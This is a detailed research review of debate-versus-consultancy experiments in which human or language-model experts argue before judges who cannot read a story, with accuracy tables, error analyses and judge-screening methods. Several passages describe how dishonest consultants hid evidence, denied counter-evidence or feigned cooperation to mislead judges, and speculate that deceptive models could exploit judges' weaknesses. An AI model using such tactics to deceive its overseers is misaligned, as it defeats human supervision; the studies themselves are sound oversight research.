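Parrish and colleagues did not regard their first result as strong evidence against debate in general. Michael and colleagues later got a positive result after they hid the story from judges, let debates run longer and allowed judges to ask questions. Because they made these changes together, their result does not show which explanation of the earlier result was right.

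## The New York University debates: design and accuracy

Michael and colleagues, some of whom had also worked with Parrish, removed the judge's access to the story. They compared human debate with human consultancy, then repeated both with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in place of the human experts.

### The protocol

The researchers also kept only questions that QuALITY's untimed readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely be enough to answer them. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Judges could seldom guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55% confident in either option.

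A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and gives a starting probability for each.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement at the same time. A statement has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be verified quotations from the story.
3. The judge reads both statements, asks questions or comments, and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see. The judge then ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
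4. In a further round, debater A writes first and debater B second, with the same limits. The judge then repeats step 3.

Simultaneous openings prevent one side from framing the debate, and they force the dishonest debater to commit to a version of the story before seeing the honest debater's. The researchers added questions from the judge because of problems in the pilots. In some pilots, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. OpenAI's informal trial had failed in much the same way.

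Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because an honest debater can misread a story. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct.

The judge could question a consultant in the same way. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotation, which was twice a debater's limits. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct.

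### The price of another round

Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of how well they did, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. The score for one debate was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Someone who answers "50%" and stops at once gets −1.

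A judge who is 80% confident after the opening statements and stops there scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. If the judge is well calibrated, the average score is 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) = −0.72.

Suppose another round would leave the judge at either 95% or 50%. A calibrated judge's possible future beliefs must average to the present 80%, so 95% must be twice as likely as 50%. The expected score improves to −0.52, or −0.57 after the penalty, so the judge should continue. But if the round would only move the judge to 90% or 70%, with equal chances, the expected improvement is slightly less than the 0.05 penalty, and the judge should stop.

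Michael and colleagues intended the penalty to be small, reasoning that a judge at 90% would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. But a calibrated judge can't count on becoming more confident, since the new arguments might point the other way. For a judge at 90%, another round is worth the penalty only if it is likely to shift their confidence by about eight points up or down. Judges often ended debates too early. Michael and colleagues suspected that this was because another round took time and effort, but the scoring rule may also have encouraged it.

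Each debater scored $\log_2$ of the final probability the judge gave their answer, so debaters competed for shares of the same probability. The scoring had no penalty for length, so a losing debater had no reason to end the debate quickly.

### Results in the four conditions

The table shows the averages for each condition. The quotation figures exclude passages that the expert had already quoted.

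| Condition | Trials | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Characters quoted per round | Calibration error | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). This evidence is fairly weak, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 points. When GPT-4 served as the expert, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

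Judges could not have reached 100%, because some of the official answers are doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called 10% arguable and another 3% more likely wrong than right. Counting the arguable ones as half correct, Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above judges' accuracy in human debate. The true ceiling may be higher, because people can sometimes guess what the question's writer had in mind. One question asks for the specialties of two doctors, which the story gives as medicine and surgery, but the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The honest debater had to defend "Unknown", and the judge chose it with 60% confidence.

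Debates were also shorter, with 68% as much text as consultancies, and debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. Judges were therefore not simply piecing together the whole story from quotations. Michael and colleagues think consultants quoted more because nobody would challenge their claims, so judges had little reason to accept a claim without evidence. In a debate, a claim that the opponent fails to refute gains some credibility even without a quotation.

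Calibration was also better in human debates, but judges were overconfident when nearly certain. When they gave an answer at least 95% probability, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Overconfidence helps to explain the scores in the last column. Accuracy was well above chance in every condition, but the average judge beat the −1 available for answering "50%" immediately only in human debate. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the score, and the rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 1% scores −6.6, and it takes nearly six perfect verdicts to bring the average back up to −1.

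### Why dishonest people were harder to catch than GPT-4

Dishonest human consultants persuaded judges to choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that judges were right almost 90% of the time when the consultant was honest, and that most errors came from the half of cases where the consultant was dishonest.

One debate shows how an opponent can help. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The honest debater answered this with a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to frame them. After three rounds, the judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence.

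In the consultancy on the same question, the judge asked the dishonest consultant for the best evidence for the other side. The consultant replied that the police had caught the Cubans with weapons, but didn't mention that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, still suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. Michael and colleagues selected this example because it shows the contrast well, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

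Judges could sometimes force a consultant to reveal the missing evidence. In another story, convicts can shorten their sentences by having their bodies altered to work on other planets, and the judge had to identify the main benefit of doing so. The dishonest consultant argued for superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps in the quotations and asked for the missing words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge then chose the reduced sentences, with 90% confidence. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical for consultancies.

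GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It was bad at defending false answers, possibly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or to discuss the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was defending a false one. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that a later project at New York University abandoned its design mainly because two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy programming questions.

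Honest GPT-4 consultants faced a different problem, proving their honesty. Catching a lie gives a judge good reason to choose the other answer, but failing to catch one doesn't prove that the consultant is honest. GPT-4 also did little to earn trust, because it quoted sparingly and 26% of what it quoted in consultancies was repetition. In one consultancy, it correctly argued that readers never find out why a murderer is after the main character. The judge asked for evidence against the other answer, that the murderer was a business rival. GPT-4 could only say that the story mentions no such rivalry, because no quotation can show that something is absent. The judge found it suspicious that evidence came only on request and chose the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

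The 13-point difference between honest and dishonest GPT-4 consultants may be due to chance, since there were only about 38 of each. The 40% figure for human consultants is firmer, though it also depends on how skilled these consultants were.

### Does debate improve as debaters do?

Michael and colleagues treat the human experts as stronger versions of GPT-4. On that reading, as the experts improve, judges become more accurate in debate (78% with GPT-4, 84% with humans) and less accurate in consultancy (80% with GPT-4, 74% with humans). This would be important because future AI systems should be more persuasive than GPT-4. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael argued that people should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough, though he noted that the study covered only one domain.

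The evidence for this trend is weak. Neither six-point change is statistically significant. The human debaters also differed from GPT-4 in more than skill, since they were willing to deceive and quoted two to three times as much per round. Quoting less could by itself have made GPT-4's debates poor. On a five-point scale for how well debaters answered each other's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5.

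In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were 4–10% more accurate with two AI advisers on opposite sides (debate) than with one (consultancy). The lack of a difference with GPT-4 therefore does not hold for AI debate in general. But the later study used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead of stories hidden from the judges, so comparing the two results can't show whether debaters became more skilled.

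### Timing, repeated stories and unusual judges

Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, but they didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, and they added GPT-4 in July. The participants also changed over these months. Most judges had plenty of practice with debates before their first consultancy, which could have made debate look better than it is. But they also brought their general experience of judging to the consultancies, which could have made debate look worse, and Michael and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

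The trials were also not independent. Each story had almost three human debates on average, and some questions were used more than once, although nobody judged two questions about the same story. The researchers found that verdicts varied about as much within a story as across all stories, so a few unusually easy or hard stories probably don't explain the result. They also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. Its coefficients imply that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies, and the difference was still significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The model did not allow for differences between the debaters or consultants, who also varied in skill.

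The judges were lay judges only in that they hadn't read the story. All 19 participants worked for the university and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They learned the correct answer after every trial and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so they knew the tricks of dishonest debaters from both debating and judging. The researchers among them also knew which condition they expected to do better, and every judge could tell whether they were facing one expert or two. People recruited from the general public would have had much less practice at spotting misleading arguments, and the study gives no direct evidence of how accurate they would be.

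## Why the New York University judges erred, and how much judges differed

Even these practised judges chose the wrong answer in about one in six human debates and one in four human consultancies. Michael and colleagues reviewed all of these wrong verdicts and tagged each with every mistake that seemed to have contributed, but they did not do this for the trials with GPT-4.

### The error table

The researchers published only percentages, but the counts can be worked out from them. An accuracy of 84% across 154 debates means 24 or 25 wrong verdicts, and only 24 fits the published percentages. So 46% of the wrong verdicts is 11 debates, and 4% is one. The consultancy percentages fit 25 wrong verdicts out of 96.

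| Source of error | What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | False premise, or official answer plainly wrong | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Question | Turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0 |
| Question | Story only implied the correct answer | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Judge | Had a false intuition that the dishonest debater played on | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
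| Judge | Stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Went by superficial behaviour | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Changed sides and stopped at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Fell for rhetoric and style | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |
| Honest debater | Did not present important evidence when it was needed | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
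| Honest debater | Did not respond to the other debater | 21% (5) | 0 |
| Honest debater | Said something false and was exposed | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Honest debater | Took part in a debate that even attentive judges found confusing | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most verdicts have several tags. The 24 debates have 58 tags and the 25 consultancies have 42. This makes it hard to say which source of error mattered most. For example, 19 of the debate tags are for honest debaters' mistakes, but those tags could come from anywhere between 11 and 19 debates.

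Comparing the two columns directly is also misleading, because judges made more errors per trial in consultancy. Inattention contributed to 38% of the errors in debates and 20% of those in consultancies, but its share of all trials was about the same: 9 of 154 debates (6%) and 5 of 96 consultancies (5%). The large difference is in errors that arose partly because the judge could not get evidence out of the consultant, which occurred in 13 consultancies (14%). If judges had been right in those 13, their accuracy in consultancy would have been 88% instead of 74%, enough to account for debate's whole ten-point advantage.

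### Missed arguments and false intuitions

Inattention was the judges' most common mistake in debates. It nearly led one judge to the wrong answer in a debate about why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. The honest debater's opening statement quoted a line about "a cache of small arms", but the judge complained that this debater hadn't mentioned arms and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater protested, and a round later the judge admitted the mistake, blaming their own state of mind the week before. Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, so judges sometimes returned to a debate they had last read days earlier.

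A false intuition is harder for a debater to correct, because the judge may never mention it. In the consultancy about Pashkov, the dishonest consultant reminded the judge of the Cuban missile crisis and repeatedly mentioned the alliance between Cuba and the Soviet Union. The alliance was real and makes selling arms to Cubans look like a move against the Americans, but it is not evidence of what this fictional spy wanted. The judge had begun at 50%, so the intuition was probably general knowledge that made one answer sound natural once the consultant brought it up, rather than a settled opinion about the question.

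### Stopping too soon

In 8 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict.

One of these debates was about the opening scene of the story "The Avenger", in which a superhuman kills the scientist who created him. The correct answer was that the killer is torn between logic and emotion, and the wrong one was that cold logic has won him over completely. The honest debater quoted a line from the scene in which a tear runs down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted a later speech in which the killer claims not to understand hate, fear, joy or love.

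The judge objected that the honest debater relied on early information, even though the question was about the opening. They said they would not normally decide after one round but expected no follow-up. They ended the debate with 70% probability on the wrong answer. In another round, the honest debater could have pointed out that the early passage was the relevant one. This verdict could reasonably have three tags, since the judge stopped early, seems to have misread the question and dismissed a clear argument.

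None of the published transcripts is labelled as a last-minute swing, but a consultancy with GPT-4 ended in a similar way. The question was why a man never leaves his apartment building, and the correct answer was that he is afraid of radiation. GPT-4 argued that he was locked in. The judge did not favour that answer in any of the first eight rounds, and at one point was 99% sure of the correct one. After the ninth round, the judge moved to 80% for the wrong answer and stopped. GPT-4 had just conceded that radiation outside had fallen without the man knowing it, which is consistent with the correct answer, as an opponent would probably have pointed out.

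Suppose all eight premature endings in the human debates had turned out right. Judges would then have been correct in 138 of 154 debates:

$$\frac{130+8}{154}\approx 90\%$$

This figure is only three points below the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, but it is the most that patience alone could have achieved. All eight judges favoured the wrong answer when they stopped, and another round would not have persuaded them all. If half had changed their minds, accuracy would have been 87%. Some of them had also made other mistakes that another round might not have exposed.

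More rounds can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. In a debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the judge was 75% confident in the correct answer after two rounds, but 99% confident in the wrong one after four. Making every judge continue would have lost some correct verdicts this way, and the error table doesn't show how many.

### Mistakes by honest debaters

The most common tag in debates marked honest debaters who failed to use important evidence. Judges could not recognise this mistake because they hadn't read the story, but the debaters could. After each debate, both debaters rated how well each side had used the available evidence, and the researchers used these surveys in their analysis.

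In "Stalemate in Space", a woman called Evelyn infiltrates the compound of Perat, an enemy commander who can read minds. The correct answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him. The honest debater opened with strong evidence, a passage saying that Perat "had accepted her at her own face value" on the basis of false memories, but then deliberately made the false claim that another woman had shot Evelyn's father. The dishonest debater exposed the lie and won. Inattention seems to have contributed too, because the judge had complained before the lie was exposed that nobody had given any evidence that Perat was fooled, despite the opening quotation.

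An honest debater can lose in the same way by accident. Another debate was about the title of "Jupiter's Joke", in which a convict called Casey is sent to deal with scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter. The correct answer was that the joke is how much less dangerous the creatures were than everyone thought. The wrong answer was that they were tricking Casey and planned to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom. The honest debater argued that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, when in fact Casey was bringing them from Mars, and admitted having read the passage too quickly. The dishonest debater admitted that the text contained no evidence of a ransom plan. The judge still chose the ransom answer with 90% confidence, mainly because the honest debater's mistake looked like a lie.

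Michael and colleagues found that judges usually punished obvious lies heavily, although the rules did not require them to. This is sensible if honest debaters rarely get facts wrong, but in these two debates it led judges to ignore how little evidence there was for the wrong answer.

The researchers expect such errors to become rarer with practice, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, so it isn't clear how much accuracy would rise. Applying the tag also involves some hindsight, because almost any losing argument looks as if it could have been better. None of the tags describes an obfuscated argument like those in OpenAI's physics debates, and the researchers did not find such arguments to be a significant problem.

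Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models as debaters. They attributed most of their human judges' errors in debate to poor performance by the correct debater, mainly a poor choice of quotations, and 25% to inattention. Weak use of evidence by the honest side is therefore probably not unique to the New York University students.

### Getting evidence out of a consultant

Judges failed to get key evidence from the consultant in 13 of the 25 consultancies they got wrong. This error was recorded only when the consultant was dishonest. Around 19 of the wrong verdicts involved dishonest consultants (judges erred in 40% of about 48 such trials), so hidden evidence contributed to about two-thirds of those.

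In the consultancy about Pashkov, the judge demanded the first 500 characters of the story and, in the next round, the last 500, but the decisive passage about the planted invoice is near the middle. The evidence was hard to find because a block of 500 characters covers less than 2% of a typical story. A judge who samples at random will almost always miss the relevant passage.

Looking for gaps works better. Each verified quotation came with numbers marking its position in the story, so a judge could see when a consultant had skipped something. The judge in the consultancy about changelings got the missing words by asking for several of these gaps by number. Even so, the consultancy took nine rounds, more than twice the average, and at one point the judge was 75% confident in the wrong answer.

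In discussions, judges agreed that human consultancies were considerably harder to judge than human debates, because they could not tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something. The participants' feedback sessions therefore dealt mostly with consultancy and GPT-4, which were also newer to them. Their advice to judges included the following:

- Ask the consultant to extend particular quotations, and to explain what the new text means.
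- Describe a version of the story in which the other answer is right. The consultant will then look for evidence against it, which gives a liar more chances to slip up.
- Ask for evidence *against* the other answer. A consultant who is asked for evidence in its favour can simply reply that the story contains none.
- Don't trust consultants just because they engage with your questions.
- If GPT-4 isn't providing much information, consider stopping with low confidence.

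The same people also served as consultants, and the sessions produced advice for dishonest consultants as well. When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, they could deny that there was any, or appear cooperative if the judge was getting suspicious. The consultant in the Pashkov case did something like appearing cooperative. Since judges and consultants were both learning, the sessions may not have made judges more accurate overall.

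### How far to trust the tags

The four researchers who did the error analysis had also been debaters and judges in the experiment. They knew which verdicts were wrong, and they may have tagged trials in which they had taken part. The paper and its appendices don't report any measure of agreement between them, or whether more than one person tagged each trial. Some of the categories are hard to tell apart, so two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a judge decided on "superficial behaviors" or was persuaded by "rhetoric and style".

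Some definitions also make little sense for consultancies. Inattention means missing a clear argument by the honest debater, but a dishonest consultant has no honest opponent. If the definition is applied strictly, all five cases of inattention in consultancy must come from the six or so trials that honest consultants lost. The researchers may have used the tag more loosely for consultancies.

The numbers are also too small to establish whether poor use of evidence by the honest debater was more common than inattention. This happened in 11 debates, and the 95% interval for their share of the errors runs from about 28% to 65%.

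A more serious problem is that the researchers tagged only wrong verdicts. To know whether a habit causes errors, one has to know how often judges with the same habit were right. The paper includes five human debates picked at random, of which judges got four right, and two of those four verdicts rested on questionable reasoning:

- One question asked which feeling two characters shared. The judge stopped after one round with 99% confidence in "alarm" over "excitement", reasoning that a prisoner would not be excited.
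- In a debate about an alien people, the dishonest debater gave up arguing and asked for the judge's vote as a favour, with emojis. The judge voted for the other side with 99% confidence, complaining that the debate had taken too long and that the emojis were annoying.

If these verdicts had been wrong, the researchers could have tagged them as cases where the judge stopped too early, followed a false intuition or went by superficial behaviour.

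Six of the wrong verdicts came from debates that ended after one round, but the researchers do not report how many debates ended that early. If a tenth did, that would be about 15 debates, and judges would have been wrong in 40% of them, compared with 13% of longer debates. If a fifth did, as one of the five randomly sampled debates did, that would be about 31, and the error rates would be 19% and 15%, so stopping early would hardly have mattered. The researchers have released the underlying records as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so others could count the one-round debates and calculate the actual error rates.

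Flawed questions are the only error category with something close to a base rate. Debaters thought 3% of official answers were more likely wrong than right, and the researchers blamed a flawed question for 13% of wrong verdicts in debate. The comparison is rough, since the category also includes questions with a false premise, but it suggests that flawed questions did cause some errors.

### How much judges differed

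Michael and colleagues report that the better half of the judges each judged at least 90% of their human debates correctly. Chance would produce much of this apparent difference in skill between judges. A judge whose true accuracy is 84% has a 51% chance of getting at least nine out of ten debates right. With eight debates, the average for 19 judges, reaching 90% means getting all eight right, which has a 25% chance.

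The two best judges have a more impressive record. Between them, they judged 36 human debates and got every one right. One was Michael himself and the other was a co-author, by the co-author's own account. If both had a true accuracy of 84%, the chance of this would be

$$0.84^{36}\approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500. But this calculation would be appropriate only if someone had picked these two judges in advance. They were picked because they did best, and in a large enough group somebody is likely to do very well by luck.

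As a rough correction, if eight equally good judges had 18 debates each, which would account for nearly all of the 154, each would have a 4.3% chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least two of them had one would be about 4%, which is still fairly unlikely but some twenty times the original figure. The exact correction depends on how many debates each judge had, which the paper does not give. The two judges were probably better than average, but the evidence for this is much weaker than "one in 500" suggests.

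The researchers' statistical model estimates the overall spread better, because it uses every judge's results and allows for chance. It estimates how much judges' underlying skill varied in each condition. The table converts those estimates into accuracies for a typical judge and for judges one standard deviation below and above, assuming that general skill and condition-specific skill vary independently.

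| Condition | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Judges differed least in human debates and most in consultancies with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues also found less variation among human judges in debate than in consultancy. This is probably because a consultancy depends more on the judge's questions, whereas in a debate the opponent also challenges the claims. The judge's questions probably mattered most with GPT-4, which often gave away that its answer was false if the judge knew what to ask. But the 52% and 97% are very rough, because there were only 76 consultancies with GPT-4, about four per judge if shared equally, and the researchers give no margins of error for the variation.

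The two perfect records also affect the main result. Without those two judges, accuracy in the remaining 118 human debates was 80% (94 correct). This probably underestimates the other judges' skill, since leaving out the best performers after the fact also removes their good luck. But Michael has said that the same two judges did comparatively worse in the other conditions. Leaving them out of every condition would therefore probably lower accuracy more in debate than in consultancy, and narrow the ten-point gap. The researchers' model allows for differences between judges, and the gap remained just barely significant.

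It is also unclear what made these two better. They may have been more careful, which other judges could learn. The co-author thought so, and guessed that more careful judging would raise accuracy in debate to at least 90%. But both were on the research team, and Michael had led the work on the debate platform and helped run the feedback sessions. They may have had a better sense than the students of how the questions were chosen and how dishonest debaters tended to argue, which a judge recruited from outside would not have.

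## Screened annotators judging debates between language models

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from outside the research team, and the two debaters were copies of the same language model. Using copies let the researchers match the debaters evenly and vary their skill, which is hard to do with people. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues had found the same ten-point gap with human experts, but from about a quarter as many verdicts.

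### Debates built from the best of 16 drafts

For each argument, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts. Another copy of the model, which could not see the story, read each draft next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claimed to be right, then gave a probability of choosing the draft's answer. The draft with the highest probability went into the debate. This method, called best-of-16 sampling, does not use information about which answer is correct, and both debaters had the same instructions.

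Each debate lasted three rounds, and the debaters wrote simultaneously in each round. The researchers told them to state a case in the first round, criticise the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. Only after several pilots did the researchers set equal word limits for debate and consultancy, to rule out that debate won because its transcripts were longer. Software verified the quotations, as at New York University.

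Each protocol had two versions. In the static version, the annotator read a finished transcript, which in consultancies included questions GPT-4-Turbo had asked in the judge's place. In the interactive version, the annotator could question the debaters or the consultant before the second and third rounds.

The test used 47 questions, each from a different story. Annotators saw each question once, under one of the four protocols, with a newly generated transcript. They gave a confidence between 5% and 95% for each answer, could not choose 50%, and had to explain their verdict in writing.

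### Accuracy and errors

The annotators gave 953 verdicts, and 161 were wrong. The published percentages are consistent with 57 errors in debates and 104 in consultancies, out of roughly 475 verdicts each. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between the protocols. The verdicts were not independent, since 21 people judged the same 47 questions. This matters less for the difference than for either accuracy alone, because the same people and questions appeared under both protocols.

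Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). It also won in every pilot that compared the two, although the researchers kept changing the prompts, models and word limits. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout.

The naive baseline of 60% came from a later batch of 24 different questions, so it is only roughly comparable. Debate accuracy varied little between batches, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap.

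Letting annotators ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates, which surprised the researchers. Parrish and colleagues' judges could not question the writers, and this result makes that a less likely reason why those judges did not benefit from arguments. A debater's failure to answer an annotator's concern contributed to only about three of the 57 errors. Perhaps the opponent had usually raised the important objections already.

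Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the annotator's explanation and the relevant part of the story for every wrong verdict. As at New York University, the main problem in consultancy was hidden evidence. Annotators failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 77 of the 104 errors, which is more than the 47 extra errors they made in consultancy. Dishonest consultants therefore deceived them about a third of the time or more.

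The main problem in debates was the honest debater's poor use of quotations, which contributed to 38 of the 57 errors. In 15 errors, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all, and in 15 the honest debater did not properly answer the opponent (the categories can overlap). False intuitions contributed to three errors, a much smaller share than at New York University, though the two teams may have applied that label differently.

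### Confidence and rejection thresholds

A rejection threshold is the confidence level below which a verdict does not count. In static debate, a threshold of 75% kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. At every threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

These figures also show how good the discarded verdicts were. If overall accuracy was 88%, the accuracy $x$ of the discarded 35% follows from

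$$0.65\times0.94+0.35\,x=0.88$$

which gives about 77%. The annotators had given these verdicts a confidence of only 55% to 70%, so they were underconfident.

The researchers compared calibration using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. A judge who gives an answer a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score penalises a judge who always answers close to 50%. Annotators scored better in debate than in consultancy, but they were also right more often in debate, so the score alone does not show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

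The threshold also left more than a third of the questions without a verdict, and those were probably the harder ones. A developer who trained a model only on the confident verdicts would give it little feedback on the questions where supervision is hardest.

### Screening without an answer key

Khan and colleagues started with 30 workers from Pareto, an annotation company that recruits by referral. All were fluent in English, had passed the company's vetting for general reasoning and earned $35 an hour. They first judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without learning the answers.

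The researchers used the second set to decide which annotators to keep. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. This left 21 of the 30 annotators. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so only one or two can have been removed for their explanations alone.

They deliberately ignored accuracy when choosing judges, because a project that supervises AI systems on questions nobody can check could not score its judges on those questions. Choosing judges by accuracy would have made the experiment easier than the task it represents. Screening for agreement still removes people who click at random or don't read the transcript, since careless answers rarely match anyone else's.

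Screening annotators by their agreement with the group also rewards shared errors. Suppose a common misconception leads most of the group to the wrong answer on 6 of the 24 questions. An annotator who answers all 24 correctly then agrees with the consensus on only 18, while one who shares the misconception agrees on all 24 but gets only 18 right. Screening would favor the less accurate annotator and make the remaining panel look more unanimous.

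The selected workers probably did not agree because they shared a mistake. After the selection, the researchers found that ranking the workers by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This check required the correct answers, so nobody could repeat it on questions without an answer key. Few people have prior beliefs about old science-fiction stories, but on a politically charged question the group could easily share a mistake.

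Twenty-four questions is also a small sample, so a worker who agrees with the consensus 80% of the time in the long run could easily score eight percentage points higher or lower by chance. Each worker also read a different transcript, so some may have been removed because the dishonest debaters in theirs were more convincing.

The 88% accuracy therefore comes from paid, vetted judges with a lot of practice. Before the test, each had judged about 110 transcripts in the pilots and another 48 in training and screening. They received no feedback after training, so they had fewer chances than the New York University judges to learn how dishonest debaters work. Screening probably raised accuracy in both protocols, but it is not an obvious cause of the gap between them, because the screening questions covered both equally.

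The annotators' accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because their success against dishonest consultants differed. Much of this variation could be chance, since each annotator faced only about 11 dishonest consultants. With so few trials, the accuracy of equally good judges would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with about 7 points over the roughly 23 debates each annotator judged.

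### Why persuasiveness helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

The paper's title refers to a different experiment, in which language models were the judges. Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament, built from four OpenAI and Anthropic models with varying amounts of selection among drafts or revision after criticism. A debater's win rate is how often the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, picks its answer. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping answers, so that neither benefited from getting the easier side. Measuring persuasiveness this way doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

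The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

so an advantage of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. They then rated each debater separately on correct answers ($E^C$) and incorrect ones ($E^I$). When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's predicted accuracy is

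$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E^I-E^C)/400}}$$

If both debaters' ratings rise by the same amount, judges' accuracy does not change. It improves only if extra skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. In the tournament, debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer. On 400 other questions, judges were also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

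In consultancy, there is no opponent to offset the added persuasiveness. A judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones scores 75%, as in the earlier example. If selecting better drafts raises these shares to 95% and 60%, accuracy falls to 67.5%, even though both kinds of consultant have become more persuasive. The model judges showed this pattern because selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

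But selection could have helped dishonest debaters in the same way, so it doesn't explain why the honest side gained more in debate. Quotations probably explain part of the difference. More persuasive debaters used more genuine quotations, and a story usually offers more support for the correct answer. Model judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations and kept the arguments. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with both, much as Parrish and colleagues had found with people.

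Another possible reason is that these models tended toward honesty. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, and the researchers rewrote the instructions several times to prevent this. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not work as well with deceptive models. If a deceptive model could exploit a judge's weaknesses as effectively as an honest one could present evidence, more skilled debaters might not make judges more accurate.

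### Which results hold for people

In one test of debaters' persuasiveness, the researchers had the annotators judge two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts and GPT-3.5 choosing from 16. These had ratings of 79 and −60 in the model-judged tournament, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main test. The annotators were significantly less accurate with both than with the GPT-4-Turbo debater.

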